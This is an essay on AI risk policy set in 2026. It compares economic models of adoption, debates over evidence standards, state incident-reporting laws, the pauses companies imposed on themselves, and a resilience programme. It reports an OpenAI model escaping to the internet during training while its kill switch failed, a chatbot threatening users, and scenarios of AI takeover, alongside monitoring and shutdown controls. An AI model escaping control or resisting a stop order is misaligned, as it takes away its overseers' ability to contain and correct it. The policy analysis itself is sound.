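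Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In their example, a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that use the technology can't give it up. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because the long-run benefits become so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Where the potential damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

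These figures are not a realistic timetable for AI. In the slower-growing case, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula keeps the new technology out of every sector for nearly 20 years, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI. The result also depends on people learning about the danger at the same rate however few of them use the technology. Developers of self-driving cars had to learn about failures by driving, and if AI is similar, adopting it very slowly would also slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise this and suggest that it might justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

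The two-period model and Acemoglu and Lensman's model apply the same principle to different decisions. In the two-period model, a government that waits does not intervene in the technology, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's, a society that waits holds back adoption while it learns, because it may be unable to undo adoption later.

Their case for regulation is that firms bear only part of the damage and so adopt the technology too quickly. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm to others would correct this, but regulators rarely know enough to set one. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, which would still be better than no rule. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making firms liable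 for harm after it happens outperforms restrictions beforehand in many scenarios, because courts can use information that regulators didn't have in advance. But liability is a weak deterrent against harm that costs far more than a company owns, since a bankrupt company can't pay.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth. Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). For an average American, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, or about six times annual consumption of $40,000, and this ratio rises as people get richer.

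How soon it reaches ten depends on how much people value extra money once they are rich. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, which is another common assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use AI at all under either assumption. Jones made up both risk figures, and the answers vary so widely that there is good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise one.

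Jones also considers a risk that society takes only once. With the more cautious attitude to money, 10% growth is worth a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to about 29%, because longer lives, unlike more money, can compensate for a risk to life. Many people will reject that conclusion. Jones points out that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

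Jones acknowledges leaving out the possibility of delaying AI until researchers have made it safer. A high acceptable risk is therefore not an argument against a pause. Someone willing to accept a 29% risk should still prefer to wait two years if safety research in that time would cut the risk from 10% to 5%.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or nearly $300 billion in the United States, would be justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. The least certain number is how effective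 the spending would be. His main case assumes that spending an amount equal to a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, and nobody knows whether that is right. The best amount to spend is zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

### When drastic measures could backfire

These calculations treat the cost of acting as a sum of money. Narayanan and Kapoor object that drastic measures could also make society more dangerous. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect the harms of AI as a normal technology to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Putting AI under the control of a few companies and agencies could make these harms worse.

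Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticise nonproliferation, which means keeping the most capable models in a few hands, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. In his World Bank slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan warns that this makes shocks more sudden when they occur. Suppose a law allows only three companies to run models that can find serious software flaws. Hospitals see few AI-assisted attacks, so they put off improving their security. Then a thief steals one of the models and sells copies, and every hospital faces skilled attackers at once, with untested defences. In their reply to Thompson for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

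If they are right, a drastic measure does harm beyond the money spent on it, and it also reduces the share of damage that later action can prevent. This is a serious objection to giving a few organisations sole control of advanced AI, but a much weaker one to a duty to report accidents, because such a duty hardly concentrates power.

The objection also depends on AI turning out to be normal, which leaders can't know in advance. They have to weigh the harm of unnecessary restrictions against the harm of having too few, so showing that one of these is large isn't enough. For some dangers, even a fragile restriction may be worth having. If it keeps a model that can help make biological weapons out of circulation for two years, governments can use the time to build up vaccine production and DNA screening. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning still applies if governments use the restriction as an excuse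 not to do that work.

Power may also become concentrated without drastic policy, and some people want early action to prevent this. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties keep access to frontier AI. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want, although the two pairs disagree about almost everything AI will do. Whether to act early and whether to centralise control are separate decisions.

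Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to invest heavily in resilience now. They warn that those who don't will be forced into extraordinary measures later, which will be more onerous and less effective. They say governments have neglected resilience because it requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking, and because officials find it easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large. So the normal technology view also supports urgent action, but to prepare hospitals and power grids rather than to restrain AI labs.

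### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024 seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, including Narayanan, called for AI policy based on science and evidence in an online article. They wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence they are waiting for.

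Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group and check that it doesn't, but subtle bias in how it describes people is much harder to detect.

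Harms without precedent are the hardest case, because there may be no sign of them until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues think those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28% per flight.

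Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of the people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled, and AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The authors should have disclosed these ties, but this doesn't make their argument wrong.

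The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce knowledge.

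Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents. Several would require companies to write down what they know. Companies otherwise have a reason not to, since lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a danger may help somebody sue. Some critics fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information.

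The line between the two kinds of rule is less clear than they suggest. An independent assessment is a process requirement, but it can delay a model by months if the company has to complete it before release. They also defend rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power, arguing that the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. But such a threshold can also miss the models it is meant to cover, because better training methods now let developers build frontier models with less computing power.

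In July 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a more detailed version of their case, which shares much with the criticism. They too warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used uncertainty to prevent action, and they say policymakers should not stay idle while the evidence is incomplete. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal action. They also disclose several authors' ties to industry.

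The two groups still differ on what governments should know before they restrict AI. Bommasani's group emphasises marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. This is a sensible test for a present-day chatbot that repeats what anyone can find online. But as Casper and colleagues point out, the marginal risk of future systems will always be somewhat speculative. A government that insists on measuring it first may have to wait until those systems exist, which could be too late for harms that can only be prevented early.

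Their agreement about gathering evidence is probably more important for leaders. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the international report that describes the evidence dilemma. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, likewise recommends that policymakers establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

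Suppose that, in the two-period model, such preparation (reporting rules, trained inspectors and rehearsed procedures) lets late action prevent 40% of the damage instead of 20%. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, expected damage falls by 2 (0.1 × 100 × 0.2). If acting costs 4 and the preparation costs 1, the expected total of damage and costs is 7.4 for preparing and then waiting, 8.4 for simply waiting, and 9 for acting now.

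Preparation is this valuable only if the government acts on what it learns. Bommasani's group suggests "if-then" protocols, in which policymakers agree in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. For example, a government could decide now that if controlled trials show that a model helps novices with a task that stands in for weapons work, the developer must delay its release until new safeguards pass an independent test. People could support this rule even if they disagree about when, or whether, that result will appear.

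## What have leaders done, and which measures make sense on either view?

The laws that governments have passed for frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information, and hardly any limit what a company may build. Since the summer, some companies have imposed limits on themselves, which they are free to drop, and their leaders have begun asking for binding ones.

### Laws that require reports

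Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published plan for finding and responding to serious risks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

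New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers of these models must publish a transparency report on each one and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

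A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the law will probably be useful mainly for what the state learns from the reports. Outsiders will learn much less, because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could at least share such reports confidentially with one another through a platform that financial regulators already use.

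The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The expert survey's threshold was much higher, at a million deaths or $100 billion. But under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or hurts somebody, so that clause would not have required OpenAI to report its September escape. Better training methods may also let capable models stay below the computing threshold.

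California uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and fines them up to $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who report dangers. Illinois does the most to verify companies' claims. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

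The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure. But many of these reports will start later than planned, because the EU has moved to postpone its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

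Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30%, or about six countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. To qualify, a country generally needed an official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, and a published record of having dealt with a specific incident since 2024, but it did not have to collect near misses. About two thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only about 40% had them for responding to an incident and learning from it. The Conference cautions that a country may have arrangements that its researchers did not find. But 13 of the 24 are high-income countries, which scored better, so the world is probably less prepared than the sample.

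### Washington and Beijing

President Trump's statements about AI risk changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he set up a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

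The last two statements are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary. One federal document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, according to Amodei. The administration has been less supportive of state laws. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, with no federal rules to replace theirs, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

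Congress may now take a different approach, since Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The most drastic bill so far, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI.

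The United States and China have started talking about AI but have put little in writing. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline could be valuable even if AI never becomes much more capable. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, for example, officials could quickly explain that it was an accident, not an attack.

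Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

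### Pauses and delays

OpenAI has interrupted its most advanced work twice. The first time, it paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed this slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

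The second pause followed the September escape. IANS reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

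During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about a system's risks of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries already use. The company describes a safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unforeseen behaviour.

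By November OpenAI had more specific rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs offline, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and a model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A working stop order would fix a fault OpenAI discovered in September, when its kill switch failed.

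Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model before anything had gone wrong with the run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to do particular jobs. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal it. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

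Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much time the world gains. His median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) is a delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

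A six-week delay could be expensive for Anthropic yet do little to slow the growth of the knowledge needed to build dangerous systems. A rival can win customers in that time, while researchers at Anthropic and its competitors keep working. The delay may still improve safety a lot if Anthropic uses it to protect the model from theft.

### Proposals for binding limits

Amodei's legislative plan would make some of these practices compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland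 supports all of this, but he doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

The plan's most unusual element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. The restriction covers only research into more capable AI, so a bank or hospital could in principle use the new model from the first day.

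Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up throughout. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

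Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and wants stricter chip controls to help preserve it.

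Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

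Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested measuring AI progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it had to choose among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Under his proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would promise not to go below a given score until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

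Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores and offering to collaborate. But he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures the model before reinforcement learning. Perplexity is also easy to game, and a cap on it would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can reward cheating.

There is some evidence for the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their general capability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

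Davidmanheim adds that the companies' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 260 (the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens). If the first model splits the passage into 130 tokens, its average error is 2.0 and its perplexity is *e*^2.0, or about 7.4. If the second splits it into 200, its average error is 1.3 and its perplexity is about 3.7, so it seems much better than the first even though it is equally good. Measuring the error per character would solve this problem but would not answer Kaplan's objections.

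### Comparing the measures

The table compares eight measures by what they would achieve under each view. "Not normal" means that AI can soon do most AI research and developers still can't reliably control it. The entries are judgements based on the evidence and arguments so far, and most of the costs are hard to quantify.

| Measure | If AI is normal | If AI is not normal | Main cost | Support and opposition |
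|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which harms are growing | Gives early warning if it includes near misses | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Three states, Amodei, and Narayanan and Kapoor support it; some critics fear it will lead to stricter rules |
| Independent audits | Expose careless practices | Check safety claims that outsiders can't verify | Fees, and access to trade secrets | Illinois, Amodei and Lifland support them; critics question auditors' independence |
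| Whistleblower protection | Brings hidden harm to light | May provide the only warning about an unreleased model | Small | California, and Narayanan and Kapoor, support it; companies may worry about leaks |
| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Reduce losses from crime and disease | Slow down misuse, but may fail against far more capable AI | Sustained public spending | Kapoor and colleagues put them at the centre; they have few opponents but compete with other spending |
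| Testing before release | Finds faults before customers do | Can find dangerous abilities, but too late for accidents in development | Delayed products | Amodei, Lifland and the World Internet Conference support it; Trump opposes "robust regulation" |
| Mandatory wait between model generations | Brings little benefit | Gives people weeks or months to study each model | Slower research, and an advantage for rivals that don't wait | Amodei and Lifland support it; Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" |
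| Limits on open models | Concentrate power and deprive defenders of tools | Keep dangerous abilities away from criminals for a time | Less competition and less independent research | Supporters of nonproliferation want them; Narayanan and Kapoor object |
| General pause | Postpones benefits for little gain in safety | Buys time for alignment research and a treaty, if rivals also stop | Potentially enormous | Lifland and Sanders support it; Amodei opposes it |

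The first five measures are worthwhile whichever side is right, if governments design them well. Incident reporting is the easiest to improve because several governments already have the laws and offices it needs. They could extend reporting duties to serious near misses, and publish totals and rates even if individual reports stay confidential. Testing has a bigger drawback because it can delay useful products. Regulators can limit delays by requiring the most demanding tests only for models with unusual capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology.

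A mandatory two-month wait before a company uses its newest model for AI research is less one-sided than the table suggests. The company loses little if AI contributes little to that research. It loses a great deal if AI does most of the work, but that is also when the wait is most needed. People who doubt that self-improvement is near therefore have less reason to oppose the rule than they might think.

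Enforcement would be harder. Companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, and Amodei himself describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. An inspector would have to decide whether an engineer who used the new model to fix a slow program was improving the next model.

The two views lead to opposite policies on open models. People who expect AI to stay normal want hospitals, universities and small companies to have capable models of their own, while people who fear an AI-enabled pandemic or loss of control want to avoid releasing models that can't be withdrawn. A government could narrow the disagreement by restricting only models that controlled trials show to be dangerous. But this rule would fail if the trials missed a danger or if another country let people download the restricted models.

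A general pause is the hardest measure to justify on both views. If AI is a normal technology, a pause would delay better medicines and cheaper services to prevent a danger that other defences could handle. Those who consider the risks urgent might see a pause as the most important measure, but pausing in one country could leave less cautious developers in the lead. A government that doubts the case for pausing now could still work out how to verify a pause. The AI workers who signed July's open letter asked for much the same thing.

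### The resilience programme

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay groups the work of building resilience roughly as follows:

- **General strength.** Governments protect the institutions that help society withstand any shock, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Knowledge and skills.** Governments hire technical experts, fund research on AI risks, and require developers of high-stakes systems to be more open.
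- **Defences that help in any future.** These include early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and encouraging software makers to use AI to find their own flaws before attackers do.
- **Measures that suit a normal technology.** Governments promote competition and open models, and divide oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these steps could make superintelligence harder to control.

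For a health ministry, a resilience programme might mean paying hospitals to install security updates within days, keeping copies of patient records where a network attacker can't reach them, and rehearsing a week without computers. The programme could also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Ordinary criminals and power cuts already shut down hospital computers, so much of this preparation would be useful anyway.

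Kapoor and colleagues announced in November that they were founding a non-profit to study such questions, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. It will measure AI progress, track AI's benefits and harms, study its effect on jobs, and propose ways to make society more resilient. The founders expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that still work when a model is misaligned or in the wrong hands.

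The main objection is that resilience only works if people can still repair the damage. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack because its staff still control the building, the backups and the power supply. After an AI takeover of the kind Christiano describes, people would have permanently lost that kind of control.

This is true after a takeover, but resilience could also make one less likely. An AI system needs money, computers and human helpers to gain power, and these are harder to get if banks detect fraud and companies secure their servers. Kapoor and colleagues also include alignment in the defences they want, so they don't propose relying on recovery alone.

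Still, these defences may not improve fast enough. A hospital that takes eleven weeks to install an update can cope with attackers who improve over years, but not with ones that improve every week. And if many organisations have prepared for the same level of attack, a system that exceeds it could defeat them all at about the same time. Spending on hospitals and power grids also does not stop a model from escaping during training, so a government that takes loss of control seriously needs safeguards inside the laboratories too, such as independent inspectors, offline training and a tested way to halt a run. OpenAI says it has already adopted the last two, but American law does not require it to keep them.
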